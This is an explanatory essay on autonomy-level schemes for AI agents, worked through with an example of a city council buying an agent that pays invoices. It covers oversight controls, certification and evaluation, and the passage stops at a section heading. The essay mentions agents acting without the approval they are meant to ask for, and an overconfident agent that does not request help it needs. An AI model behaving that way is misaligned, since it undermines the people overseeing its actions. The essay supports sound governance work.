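# Autonomy levels for AI agents: what they tell a buyer about risk

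## Autonomy levels and the purchase of AI agents

An autonomy level is a step on an ordered scale of how far a system acts without a person. Engineers have used such scales since the 1970s, first for remote-controlled machines and later for cars. Researchers are now drawing up versions for AI agents, usually with five levels, modelled on SAE J3016, the industry standard for driving automation. An organisation buying an agent may therefore find a level in the sales documents and have to work out how much the level indicates about the agent's risk.

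An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as sending email, changing records or making payments. This is a working definition, because the field has no agreed one. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, compare two company definitions. OpenAI calls agents "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic reserves the word for systems in which the language model directs its own steps and tool use. A fixed script that reads a bill, looks up the order and pays would arguably meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's.

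*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) includes only products that reliably make at least three tool calls on their own, have write access to a computer, choose among their tools and cope with loosely worded instructions. Thirty products met these and some other criteria at the end of 2025. Thirteen of them were enterprise workflow platforms, which businesses use to build agents for their own routine tasks.

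### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a city council wants an agent to process and pay supplier invoices. The agent would read the accounts mailbox, match each invoice to a purchase order and a delivery note, enter it in the ledger and send the payment to the bank. It could also edit supplier records, including bank details, because suppliers sometimes change banks. A finance clerk would have to approve any payment above $10,000.

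A permission is something the agent's tools, accounts and credentials let it do in the buyer's systems. The council's agent has permission to read mail, write to the ledger, edit bank details and release money. An approval step is a point where the agent must wait for a person to say yes before it acts. The council's agent has only one, at $10,000. Capability is how well the agent can do a task, whether or not it is allowed to.

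An agent's permissions don't show how often it makes mistakes. An agent that misreads one invoice in fifty can have the same permissions as one that misreads one in five thousand, and the council could set the same $10,000 approval threshold for both. The threshold also doesn't cover changes to bank details, which nobody has to approve, so a forged email in the name of a real supplier could divert months of payments, each under $10,000.

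*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) uses separate scales for what an agent can do and how much autonomy an organisation allows it. "Permission" in the title means this allowed autonomy, which is a broader idea than accounts and credentials. If an agent is at the third capability level, which the paper likens to a junior operator, its owner may allow it autonomy up to level three but can also choose a lower level.

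Neither scale measures reversibility, meaning how easily an action's effect can be undone, if at all. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a system's design determines whether a person must approve an action, but whether the action can be undone depends on the action itself. A ledger entry is easy to correct, but a payment that has reached a fraudster's account is hard to recover, whether or not a clerk approved it.

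### What the council can see at each step

Most of what researchers know about how public bodies buy AI comes from a few interview studies. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. The sample leans towards large cities, and the purchases covered all kinds of AI, from chatbots to gunshot detectors. Still, the council would buy its invoice agent through much the same process.

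The purchase starts when the finance department has a backlog and writes down what it wants. Sellers already have an advantage at this stage, because in many cities their sales staff do much of the teaching about what AI can do. One procurement specialist told Johnson and colleagues, "I don't really know what the risks are to working with AI." Another participant's team bought a chatbot service without ever discussing the risk of false answers with the seller.

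Then the council invites offers, typically through a request for proposals, and sellers respond in writing. Many US governments now add the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions from the GovAI Coalition, a group of state and local governments. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 completed forms. Sellers explained what their product was for fairly well, but 21 forms contained no performance results. When sellers did give a figure, it tended to look like "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", with no description of the test. None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset.

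Sellers are sometimes reluctant to answer because, as they told Kuehnert and colleagues, competitors could obtain anything they wrote through public records requests. Many sellers also build on another company's model and cannot see how it was trained, so they may be unable to answer some of the council's questions.

Public sources fill few of the gaps. Staufer and colleagues looked for safety information on their 30 agents and found no public information for 135 of 240 entries. Only four agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself, as distinct from the underlying model.

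At the evaluation step, a committee scores the offers. In one city that Johnson and colleagues describe, ten employees each scored every proposal on several criteria, then met to pick three finalists for a live demonstration. A demonstration shows the agent working on invoices that the seller chose. The written answers are also hard to score, because each seller reports results on its own data and cities have no common test for comparing them. One privacy specialist said her department asked for a measure of statistical fit and then did not know whether the number it received was good.

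The cities had to negotiate and sign a contract before they could use a system behind a seller's paywall. Several employees regretted their terms only after harms appeared in use, and cities often did not renegotiate. One city discovered that its contract entitled it to five support calls.

After the contract is signed, someone connects the agent to the ledger and the bank, creates its accounts and sets the approval threshold. This is the one step where the council knows things the seller does not, such as how untidy its purchase orders are and which suppliers invoice twice by mistake. This step also turns the product into a particular agent with particular permissions. For platforms that let customers build agents, Staufer and colleagues documented the most capable version a customer could readily configure, which may be quite different from the version the council ends up running.

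Finally, updates continue for as long as the council uses the agent. Employees described sellers who added AI features to software already under contract and refused to let the city opt out. Other employees could not find a way to switch such features off. With agents, the change may come from the underlying model, since nearly all of the products in the Index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. A new version of one of these models could change how the agent handles an ambiguous invoice, even if the seller changed nothing.

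Many purchases skip most of this process. Johnson and colleagues found that cities usually acquire AI by other routes: free accounts, donations, another government's contract, or a purchasing card for anything below a set price. No committee scores those offers, so a short label might be the only risk information anyone reads before the agent starts work.

### Where the scales came from

The best-known early autonomy scale, from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), had nothing to do with purchasing. The report reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles equipped with cameras and mechanical arms. Divers were close to the depths at which the work became too dangerous, and computers were getting small and cheap. Designers had to decide how to divide the job between the computer and the operator on the surface.

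Sheridan and Verplank described ten levels for dividing a job between a person and a computer. At level 1 the person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out. At level 2 the computer lists options, at level 3 it recommends one, and at level 4 it selects an action that the person may or may not take. At level 5 the computer carries out its choice if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person stops it in time. From level 7 upwards the computer does the job by itself. At level 7 it always reports to the person afterwards, at level 8 it reports only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides that it should. At level 10 it also decides whether to do the job at all.

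The council's invoice agent sits at level 5 on the ladder for a $12,000 payment and at level 7 or above for a $900 one, so a single number would have to be an average or a worst case. The levels also measure different things. Those up to level 6 concern who chooses and who can intervene, whereas levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the person hears afterwards, so an agent could move from 7 to 8 and make exactly the same payments. None of the levels refers to the sum at stake or the chance of getting it back. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published descriptions more seriously than expected.

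That same year, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) proposed a finer version, which graded four functions (gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting) separately from low to high. The invoice agent might score high on gathering and analysis, because it reads every email and does all the matching unaided, and lower on decision and action, because the clerk still has a say over large payments. A rival product might leave the reading to staff and then pay whatever they enter. Both could receive the same overall grade, but the council would need quite different safeguards for each.

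Parasuraman and colleagues also stressed that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. A clerk who used to type in invoices, for example, now checks an agent's work, which may be harder to do well. Their model was for designers, who could set each of the four grades themselves, whereas a buyer gets an agent whose grades somebody else has already set.

### The case for a standard label

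There is still a good case for having a label, first because it gives the council and the seller a shared vocabulary. If "agent" covers both a fixed script and a system that plans its own work, they can agree on a contract while picturing different products. Lassiter and Bent cite work by Shome and colleagues in which users misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent.

One such vocabulary is already spreading. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) names five levels after the user's role, from operator to observer. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* adapts this scheme, and Staufer and colleagues (Feng among them) used the original scheme's second level as the minimum for entry to the Index.

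A label would also make offers easier to compare. Many of the employees in the seven cities lacked the time or training to assess technical answers, and some wanted a third party to vet products for them. Kuehnert and colleagues found that agencies already rely on SOC 2 and ISO certificates as shortcuts. These certificates attest to a seller's general organisational practices and have little to do with how a model behaves, whereas an autonomy level would at least concern the product.

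The most practical argument for autonomy levels is that a label can determine which safeguards an agent needs. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) adopts the five user roles and maps them to three risk tiers. Levels 1 and 2 indicate low risk, levels 3 and 4 medium risk, and level 5 high risk. A low-risk agent needs documentation and audit logs, a medium-risk agent also needs safeguards such as a kill switch and closer monitoring, and a high-risk agent needs measures such as third-party validation. A finance department with no AI specialist could follow a rule like this.

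In ARC, however, the autonomy level only partly determines the risk tier. Liu and colleagues also score twelve dimensions of risk, including reversibility, data sensitivity and the authority to act, and a top score on any one of them puts the agent in the high tier. Full authority to execute transactions gets a top score, so the council's agent, which can move money, would probably be in the high tier at any autonomy level. Liu and colleagues designed ARC for organisations that build their own agents and can inspect them when filling in the form, but the council would have to rely on a brochure.

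### Four tests for a label

An autonomy label is useful to a buyer only if different raters agree on it, it tracks harm, someone other than the seller can check it, and it stays accurate after purchase.

Agreement is the most basic of these. The seller's product manager, the council's IT officer and an outside auditor should arrive at the same level when given the same documents. Small disagreements may not matter. Under ARC, levels 3 and 4 are in the same band, but the choice between levels 4 and 5 can decide whether the council has to pay for outside validation.

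Tracking harm is a harder standard for autonomy levels to meet. Here, harm means a consequence that someone actually suffered, not one shown to be possible in a test. If levels are informative, agents at higher levels should cause more frequent or larger losses than agents at lower levels doing similar work. The council should also learn something from the level that it could not learn from a plain list of permissions. One agent might ask the clerk about every payment but be able to change bank details unseen. Another might pay bills of up to $200 without asking, to suppliers already on file. The first could lose far more money, even though the second acts with less supervision.

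Whether anyone can check a label depends largely on how specific the claim behind it is. The council can test the statement "waits for approval above $10,000" in an afternoon by submitting an invoice for $10,001. It can do much less to test a statement like one in the FactSheet study, where a seller wrote that a mandatory human review process managed the risk of bias but did not say what the reviewers did. Timing also matters, because a council that gets access only after signing will have committed the money before it can check the label.

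A printed label may be least suited to staying accurate after purchase. Suppose that in the third month the approval queue grows too long, and a manager raises the threshold from $10,000 to $50,000. The agent now acts alone on many more payments, although the seller has changed nothing and the sales document still shows the old level. Liu and colleagues tell users to reassess an agent whenever its capabilities, tools or setting change. Someone at the council therefore has to notice the new threshold and recognise it as such a change.

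## What the schemes for AI agents measure

When the council's manager raises the approval threshold from $10,000 to $50,000, the agent's level may change, depending on which set of levels the seller used. A buyer could come across at least five sets, all published since early 2025. Most run from 1 to 5, but they aren't interchangeable, because a 4 describes the user's job in one set and how the software was written in another.

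### What the user has to do

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* grades agents by the user's role. Feng, McDonald and Zhang define autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to run without its user, so the developer chooses the level. They illustrate this with an imaginary agent that has the same model, tools and computer at all five levels. At each level it gets the same request, to explain what generative AI has done to the US economy since ChatGPT came out.

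At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the work and decides when the agent acts. The agent suggests queries when the user opens a search engine, and code when the user opens a code editor. At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the tasks. They need a shared view of progress and a way to hand control back and forth. OpenAI's Operator is a level 2 agent, although its name matches the user's role at level 1.

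At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent plans and does most of the work, but asks for the user's preferences and expertise. The user can pause it and request changes, but may not be able to take over. The developer has to let the user give more detailed feedback than a yes or no. At level 4 the user is an approver, and hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. The user must be able to approve consequential actions and set the conditions under which the agent asks. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch.

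Levels 3 and 4 can look alike on a screen, since both agents stop and ask questions. The level 3 agent asks what the user wants from the report, while the level 4 agent picks a format itself and asks the user to approve it.

Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and act on it. In practice, agency depends heavily on an agent's tools. An agent with only a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs in the background all day with nobody watching. An agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has a lot of agency but little autonomy. For the council's agent, agency includes the bank connection and the ability to edit supplier records, which the autonomy level doesn't cover.

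The definition of "user" also matters to a buyer because it includes other AI agents. Suppose the seller's product has a supervisor agent that sends invoices to a payment agent and approves the large ones. The payment agent could then be at level 4, where the user is an approver, even if no person ever sees a payment.

### How much the agent does alone

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the levels for self-driving cars to measure how much an agent does without direction from its principal, the person or people it acts for. At A.0 the agent can do only what the principal dictates. At A.1 it automates a single task. At A.2 it automates several, but the principal has to stay engaged and ready to take over. At A.3 it does most tasks alone and needs the principal's input for critical decisions. At A.4 it does everything alone in certain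 circumstances, and the principal oversees it otherwise. At A.5 it does everything without oversight.

The result depends on how one counts tasks. Reading an invoice, matching it, entering it and paying it could be four tasks or one, and the scale has no rule for deciding which.

Autonomy is one of four dimensions on which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel classify agents. Another is efficacy, which is how much an agent can affect its environment. They base the efficacy level on the size of the agent's effect (observation only, constrained, intermediate or comprehensive) and the setting (simulated, mediated or physical). In a mediated setting, the agent affects the outside world only through people. An agent that can only observe gets E.0 in any setting. A constrained agent in a simulation gets E.1, and each step up in effect or setting adds one level, up to E.5 for comprehensive control of something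 physical, such as critical infrastructure.

A bank payment has no obvious place in this grid. The council's agent sends most of its payments with no person in between, so the setting isn't mediated, but it isn't physical either, because the agent doesn't handle tangible objects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think the difference between advising and acting matters. They contrast an AI adviser that recommends trades with one that executes trades worth millions, but the grid has no column for the second. They describe the grid as a heuristic and suggest speed, scale and reversibility as possible additions.

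They also mention a more exact measure called empowerment, which is how far an agent's actions can influence what it later senses. It runs from 0 to 1, with cut-offs at 0.33 and 0.67 separating constrained, intermediate and comprehensive effects. This would be an odd measure for a finance department, because an agent that pays a fraudster may never sense the consequences, so it could score low and still lose a lot of money.

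Goal complexity, the third dimension, runs from an agent with a single goal it can pursue directly (GC.1) to one that generates its own goals (GC.5). Generality, the fourth, runs from mastery of one task, such as a single game (G.1), to mastery of the whole range of human cognitive tasks (G.5). Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the four grades together an agentic profile and give four examples.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
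|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a program that plays Go | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 |

The two language models are long out of date, but the comparison is still valid. AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same autonomy grade, A.3, although AlphaGo can only place stones on a simulated board and Claude can operate a web browser. A buyer who saw only the grade could not tell which of the two it described. The profile can also change while the underlying model stays the same, for instance when a developer adds tools or memory.

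Researchers have not agreed on which dimensions to use alongside autonomy. Lassiter and Bent use five in total, including one for how well an agent keeps its memory, context and intent consistent over time. They include generality in a dimension called learning and adaptation.

A revised version of the profiles paper, *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance*, came out in *Nature* in August 2026. Its abstract has the same four dimensions, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel now claim more for them. In the 2025 abstract they offered developers, policymakers and the public an "opportunity to develop governance approaches". In the new one they say that the profiles provide "guidance for effective AI governance". The title now includes the word "profiles" too, which suggests that they want people to read the four grades together.

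### What the owner allows

An organisation that has graded an agent in these ways still has to decide how much freedom to give it. *Separating Capability from Permission*, by six ExxonMobil employees, proposes a procedure for this based on the paper's two scales.

| Step | Allowed autonomy (A) | Capability (C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does one bounded task when a person calls it ("hands on") | Recognises patterns or returns results on request |
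| 2 | Gives advice, and people carry out every action ("instructions on") | Reasons well enough to help people decide |
| 3 | Carries out workflows under supervision ("eyes on") | Plans, uses tools and completes tasks that people define |
| 4 | Pursues a goal within fixed limits, without approval of each step ("mind on") | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal |
| 5 | Acts within policies that people set beforehand ("mind off") | Runs an entire operation, monitoring and adapting as it goes |

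Reviewers start with capability, which sets the ceiling on allowed autonomy. They then ask whether the risk is acceptable, using a questionnaire that ExxonMobil already had for other kinds of AI. If it isn't, they consider a lower level of allowed autonomy. If the risk is too high even at A1, the company shouldn't deploy the agent until the developers have redesigned it.

The framework's most concrete rule is for A3, where every action must have a person's approval, be reversible, or come with a mechanism that limits the damage. Read literally, the framework allows an A1 agent to carry out a small task when a person calls it but allows an A2 agent only to advise, so an agent can be permitted to do less at a higher level.

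ExxonMobil has applied the framework to a system that finds and repairs gaps in its drilling data. A supervisor agent receives a request such as "find and fix data gaps" and passes it to specialised agents. One locates the gap, another reads the job logs to find the cause, and a third starts a job to fill in the missing data. Each specialised agent is C3 by itself, but Zheng and colleagues, the ExxonMobil team, rate the whole system C4 because it breaks a goal into steps and coordinates several agents to complete them. A buyer who assessed each agent separately would underrate what they can do together.

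The company could therefore have allowed A4, but it runs the system at A3. An unchecked repair job can corrupt data further down the line, introduce errors that go unnoticed or waste a lot of computing power, so a person monitors the results and approves consequential actions. Zheng and colleagues consider A3 justified because staff can check outputs against an independent record, each agent reasons over only three or four steps at a time, and the repairs are reversible. Reversibility is weak protection against unnoticed errors, though, since people can't reverse a mistake they haven't found. The company wouldn't need to rate the system's capability again to run it at A2, where the system would recommend repairs and staff would carry them out.

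A second ExxonMobil system helps engineers make decisions about oil and gas wells. The engineers have about 20,000 field reports to review each year. The system is C3 but only A2, so it gives advice and never acts on the equipment. Engineers can't undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is down the well, and they have no independent record to check the system's answers against.

Both systems run one step below their ceiling, although the framework doesn't require that. Zheng and colleagues explain clearly how reviewers reached each level but leave the empirical results to later work, so there is no evidence yet about whether the levels prevented any losses.

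### What the model controls, and who should pay

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) grades agents by how much the AI model controls program flow, meaning which instructions run and in what order.

The lowest class is a simple processor, in which the program just prints the model's output. In a router, the output determines which of two paths the program takes. In a tool call, the model chooses a function and its inputs. In a multi-step agent, the model also decides whether to continue and what to do next, but people still decide which functions exist. A fully autonomous agent writes and runs new code, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should build one.

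An agent can rank much higher on this scale than on one that grades the user's role. Feng and colleagues describe an imaginary agent that has a tool for executing code at all five of their levels, including those where the user directs everything. Read literally, the program-flow scale puts any agent that writes and runs code in the top class, no matter how often it stops to ask the user. That reading is disputable, because Mitchell and colleagues elsewhere reserve "fully autonomous" for agents that can run their own code "beyond predefined constraints". A seller could argue that its agent isn't fully autonomous because it runs code only in a sealed-off environment.

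*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), from the think tank interface, borrows from the same scale to propose a way to decide who should be liable when an agent causes harm. Its five levels combine the breadth of the agent's functions, control over when and how it acts, and its access to outside tools and environments. The proposal is inspired by the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which moves criminal liability for how a car drives itself from the person in charge of the car to the company behind it.

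Interface would generally hold users liable at low levels and shift liability towards developers at high ones. The brief is inconsistent about where the shift begins. In the summary, responsibility starts to move at level 3, but in the main text users are still likely to be liable at level 3 and the shift comes at level 4. This ambiguity is unfortunate because many business agents would probably fall around those levels.

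The brief also discusses strict liability, under which a party has to pay even if it took reasonable care. Interface thinks level 5 agents may be risky enough to justify this and that levels 1 to 3 probably aren't. For level 4, the answer would depend on whether the agent has built-in checks, such as sign-off for transactions. Users would keep some responsibility at every level, because people who expected someone else to pay might deploy very autonomous agents carelessly. These are suggestions to courts and legislators, so the council couldn't rely on them in a dispute today.

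### The invoice agent under each scheme

The schemes would classify the council's agent, with its original $10,000 threshold, roughly as follows.

| Scheme | What it grades | The invoice agent | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | The user's role | Level 4 (approver) | Whether changing bank details counts as consequential |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Tasks done alone, plus three other dimensions | A.3 or A.4, E.3 or E.4, GC.2 or GC.3, G.1 | Which decisions are critical, and where bank payments belong |
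| *Separating Capability from Permission* | Allowed autonomy and capability | C3, but acting at A4 | Whether it can work from an open-ended goal |
| Mitchell and colleagues | The model's control of program flow | Multi-step agent, fourth of five | How the seller wrote the code |
| Interface | Breadth, control and access | Level 3 or 4 | How much weight each criterion gets |

Nearly every row has a 3 or a 4 in it, but the levels diverge once the council changes something. Raising the threshold to $50,000 leaves the agent at level 4 in the user-role scheme, because setting the conditions for approval is a normal control at that level. So would raising it to $1 million, as long as the clerk still had to approve something.

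That scheme is harder to apply to changes in bank details. Level 4 requires approval for consequential actions, and redirecting a supplier's payments is surely consequential, yet the agent can do it without approval. Level 5 doesn't fit either, because the clerk has a real say over large payments. Careful raters could reasonably disagree about which level to assign.

The ExxonMobil framework is the most useful to the council because it rules out running the agent as planned. A $900 payment goes out without approval, is hard to reverse and has nothing to limit the damage, so it breaks the rule for A3. The agent is in effect acting at A4, which isn't allowed for a C3 agent. The council could fix this by having a clerk approve every change of bank details and by holding small payments overnight so that someone can cancel them. But if a reviewer rated the same agent C4 because it can work from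 a goal like "keep our suppliers paid", A4 would become possible, and the decision would depend on the council's own judgement of the risk.

Classification by program flow depends on something the clerk can't see. One seller might write a fixed script that reads, matches and records each invoice, and use the model only to choose between "pay" and "hold". That product is a router, two classes below a multi-step agent. Another seller might let the model decide every step. The two products could show the clerk identical screens and make identical payments. The router could also pay every forged invoice it received, because it only needs to be able to choose "pay" to do so.

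Interface's criteria suggest different levels for this agent. Its narrow job suggests a low level, but it starts work by itself whenever an email arrives, which suggests a high one. Its access to the mailbox, ledger and bank falls somewhere in between. If a court followed the main text of the brief, the council would probably bear a loss at level 3 and the seller would start to share it at level 4, so the council would have a reason to argue for the higher level.

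The difficulty arises partly because one label has to cover several jobs. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), from the University of Southern Denmark, criticises existing scales for sorting systems into a few classes by subjective judgement. It proposes a continuous score for each task, based on how the user delegates to the agent, consults with it and collaborates with it. The council could then score small payments and changes of bank details separately.

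The Danish researchers tested their score in a simulation of the beer distribution game, an exercise in which companies along a supply chain order stock from one another. They found only a weak link between autonomy and a company's costs. More autonomy helped companies near the start of the chain and hurt those near the customer, so even with a precise score, a buyer would need to know where in the chain the agent was working.

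### Which levels are meant to measure risk

Mitchell and colleagues make the strongest claim, that "risks to people increase with the autonomy of a system". They collected statements about agents from research, product marketing, industry surveys and news articles, and identified fourteen values in them, such as accuracy, privacy and efficiency. They then judged how a higher autonomy level affects each value. They found that the risk grows for privacy, safety and security, and that both the benefits and the risks grow for efficiency and a few other values.

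This argument about what could go wrong is sensible, but it doesn't compare recorded harms at different levels. One of their examples, that an agent with access to a bank account could drain it, also fits the scale poorly. The danger comes from the access, which a router can have as easily as a multi-step agent.

Interface makes a narrower claim, that agents at the top of its scale may be dangerous enough for strict liability. Its levels include breadth of function and access to outside systems, so they should reflect risk better than a measure of autonomy alone. But a buyer can't tell from the level which factor raised it.

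Kasirzadeh and Gabriel tie the level of risk mainly to efficacy, which they call "a loose proxy" for an agent's causal power. They use the autonomy grade to decide how much oversight an agent needs. Periodic review may be enough at A.1, while an A.4 agent may need continuous monitoring and a way to override it. A seller who quoted only the autonomy grade from an agent's profile would leave out the efficacy grade, from which a buyer can learn the most about potential damage.

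Feng and colleagues think their levels could help with risk assessment, and they would like outside bodies to certify the levels, but they don't present them as a measure of risk. They give an example in which the levels mislead. In a safety test of whether an agent can earn money by itself, a level 5 agent succeeds and a level 4 agent fails because it stops for approval. If a user can let the level 4 agent continue with one click, the two are about equally risky. Liu and colleagues added other factors when they built a risk framework on these levels.

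In the ExxonMobil framework, reviewers consider risk, among other things, before they choose an allowed level, so a riskier job can get a lower level. The system for oil and gas wells has a lower level than the one for data repair because mistakes in a well are worse. A buyer who assumed that a lower level meant less risk would wrongly conclude that the well system was safer. The seller can't supply the council's allowed level, because it depends on the council's own payments, staff and tolerance for loss. The seller can supply at most a capability level, which is a claim about how skilled the agent is.

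## How a level is assigned to a real product

A seller can choose an autonomy level for its own agent and advertise it. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang suggest that an outside body should check the level first, and they sketch a test for this. Staufer and colleagues have rated the 30 products in their Index on the same five levels by reading what the companies publish, and Anthropic has studied how much freedom people give its coding agent in practice. The council could learn from all three, but none yet provides a dependable level for its invoice agent.

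### The autonomy certificate

An autonomy certificate would be a digital document stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. It would apply to one set of technical specifications, such as the model, prompts and tools, and to one environment. A third party would issue it to the developer, who would store it with the agent's metadata so that other developers and agents could read it. Feng and colleagues suggest that the issuer could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as the evaluator METR, or a company. Their closest analogy is the certificates that Cloudflare, a web security company, offers to websites that meet basic configuration requirements.

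The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", modeled on a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Both set out objectives, arguments that the system meets them, evidence, and the conditions under which the arguments hold, but an autonomy case only has to show that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. For a level 4 invoice agent, the developer might submit logs in which the agent stopped at every payment above $10,000, even when the supplier had marked the invoice urgent.

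The certifier would then run private tests on the agent. If the results matched the autonomy case, the certifier would issue a certificate for that level. Otherwise, it would ask for a revised agent or a revised case.

A change to the agent's specifications or environment can invalidate the certificate. Feng and colleagues give the example of adding a tool that can manipulate a database, because the agent might then need approval in new situations. The developer would have to repeat the certification, though perhaps faster if the update was minor. Sellers who build on another company's model might have to renew the certificate with each new version.

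It's less clear whether a change made by the buyer invalidates the certificate. Raising the approval threshold to $50,000 doesn't change the model, prompts, tools or environment, so the certificate would arguably remain valid.

Feng and colleagues have developers in mind more than buyers. A developer could use the certified level to decide what to test, such as long-term planning in agents at levels 4 and 5 or the timing of requests for feedback at levels 2 and 3. The level could also help developers combine agents. A system of only level 1 agents would wait for instructions, while one of only level 5 agents might be hard to steer or debug.

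Even a correct certificate would give the council only limited information about risk. Feng and colleagues point out that a level 4 agent that needs just one easy approval to act is about as risky as a level 5 agent.

### Testing how much help an agent needs

A certifier could measure an agent's level by reading its code, which is inexpensive and avoids the danger of running it, but Feng and colleagues think this reveals too little about how the agent and its user interact. Ordinary capability benchmarks don't help much either, because a developer can change an agent's autonomy without changing its capabilities.

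One proposed method is an "assisted evaluation", in which a standby user, either a person or another AI agent, can help the agent with benchmark tasks. The evaluator sets a success threshold T, such as 80%, and proceeds as follows.

1. Run the agent with no help. If it scores at least T on all the main tasks, it is a level 5 agent.
2. If it falls short, run it again with a user who does what a level 4 user does, such as approving and rejecting actions. The user keeps a log of every involvement.
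3. If it still falls short, add the kinds of help that belong to level 3, then level 2, then level 1, until the agent reaches T.
4. Use the logs from the successful round to decide which level best describes the user's involvement.

Let S(k) be the agent's score when the user may help as much as a level k user does. The agent's level is the largest k for which S(k) is at least the threshold T.

Identifying a level 1 agent this way takes five rounds. To save money, the evaluator can start at the agent's likely level, then give less help if the agent passes and more if it fails.

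### An agent that isn't good enough to run alone

Suppose a seller builds an agent to run unattended overnight. The evaluator sets the passing score, T, at 80%. The agent fails without help, scoring 60%, but passes with 85% when a user approves or rejects its actions, so the evaluator assigns it level 4.

But the seller designed the agent to run unattended, and that's how the buyer will use it. Feng and colleagues define an agent's level by how it is "designed to operate", so this is a level 5 agent. Because the agent is bad at its job, the test gives it a lower level than the one at which it will run. If the benchmark tasks were invoices, it would get 40 out of 100 wrong with nobody watching, while its label implied that a clerk was approving the important ones.

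The discrepancy comes from the essay's wording. The essay defines a level by how much user involvement the developer designed for. Feng and colleagues then introduce the evaluation as a way to measure the involvement "requested by an agent", but the procedure finds the "minimum level of user involvement needed" to pass the threshold. Requested and needed involvement are the same if an agent asks for help exactly when it needs it. An overconfident agent needs a lot of help but doesn't ask for it, and a buyer would particularly want to know about that.

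The second round also poses a practical problem for level 5 agents, which by definition give the user no way to approve anything. The evaluator would have to add an approval step, and would then be testing a different product from the one on sale.

One could defend the result by treating the certificate as a limit on the level at which the agent may operate. A 4 would then mean that nobody should run this agent without approvals, which is good advice for an agent that scores 60% alone. A careful certifier would also notice that the unattended version never stops to ask, and would refuse to certify it at level 4. But if the certificate is a limit, the evaluation mostly measures competence, which Feng and colleagues wanted to keep separate from autonomy. The ExxonMobil framework also uses competence to limit autonomy, but it grades the two on separate scales.

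The level also depends on T, and the essay doesn't recommend a value for it. The same agent would be at level 5 with T at 50%, and at level 3 or below with T at 90%. A strict certifier who set a high threshold would therefore assign lower levels, which sound safer. If a better model raised the unaided score from 60% to 82%, the agent would move from level 4 to level 5 without any change in how closely people supervised it.

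A simple fix would be to run the agent with its default settings, record what it asks for, and report its score next to the level. The agent in the example would then be rated "level 5, 60%", and the council would probably not buy it. Feng and colleagues present the evaluation as a sketch, so a certifier could make this kind of change and keep the rest.

### Certifying an installed agent

A more recent proposal assesses agents that an organisation has already installed. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft from a group that includes the benchmarking organisation MLCommons, describes a profile for each agent that a financial institution deploys. The institution claims that the agent works reliably at a stated autonomy tier, under stated operating conditions, types of action and controls. The same product would need one profile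 for read-only access in a test environment and another for use with live credentials.

The tiers run from T0 to T4 and depend partly on what happens when the agent can't continue. A T3 agent handles the whole task but asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a predefined trigger. A T4 agent acts without real-time approval, and software blocks anything outside its limits. The council's agent would probably be T3, with the $10,000 threshold as a trigger. The council would also have to list the types of action it permits, so an auditor could see "edit supplier bank details" on the list and question it.

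Profiles have three stages of evidence. An "asserted" profile relies on the institution's own records. A "validated" profile requires the institution to test the agent in its own environment, and a "verified" profile requires a qualified independent assessor to run the same tests. Hsu and colleagues want claims that evidence can disprove. The claimed tier fails if the approval logs show people accepting everything by reflex, and the claimed controls fail if one of them is documented but missing from the running system.

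A new model, new tools, wider credentials or weaker controls can void a profile or narrow what it covers. Raising the approval threshold to $50,000 would probably count as weakening a control, so this proposal deals with the manager's decision better than the autonomy certificate does.

The council would get its answer only after signing the contract, because nobody can profile an installation that doesn't exist yet. Hsu and colleagues separately suggest a baseline profile for platforms on which employees build their own agents. The profile would include a maximum autonomy tier that software enforces for every agent built on the platform. A single agent that exceeded the tier would disprove the claim that the limit holds. A platform seller could offer this evidence before the sale, but it would cover only containment, not the quality of the agents' work.

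### Levels from public documents

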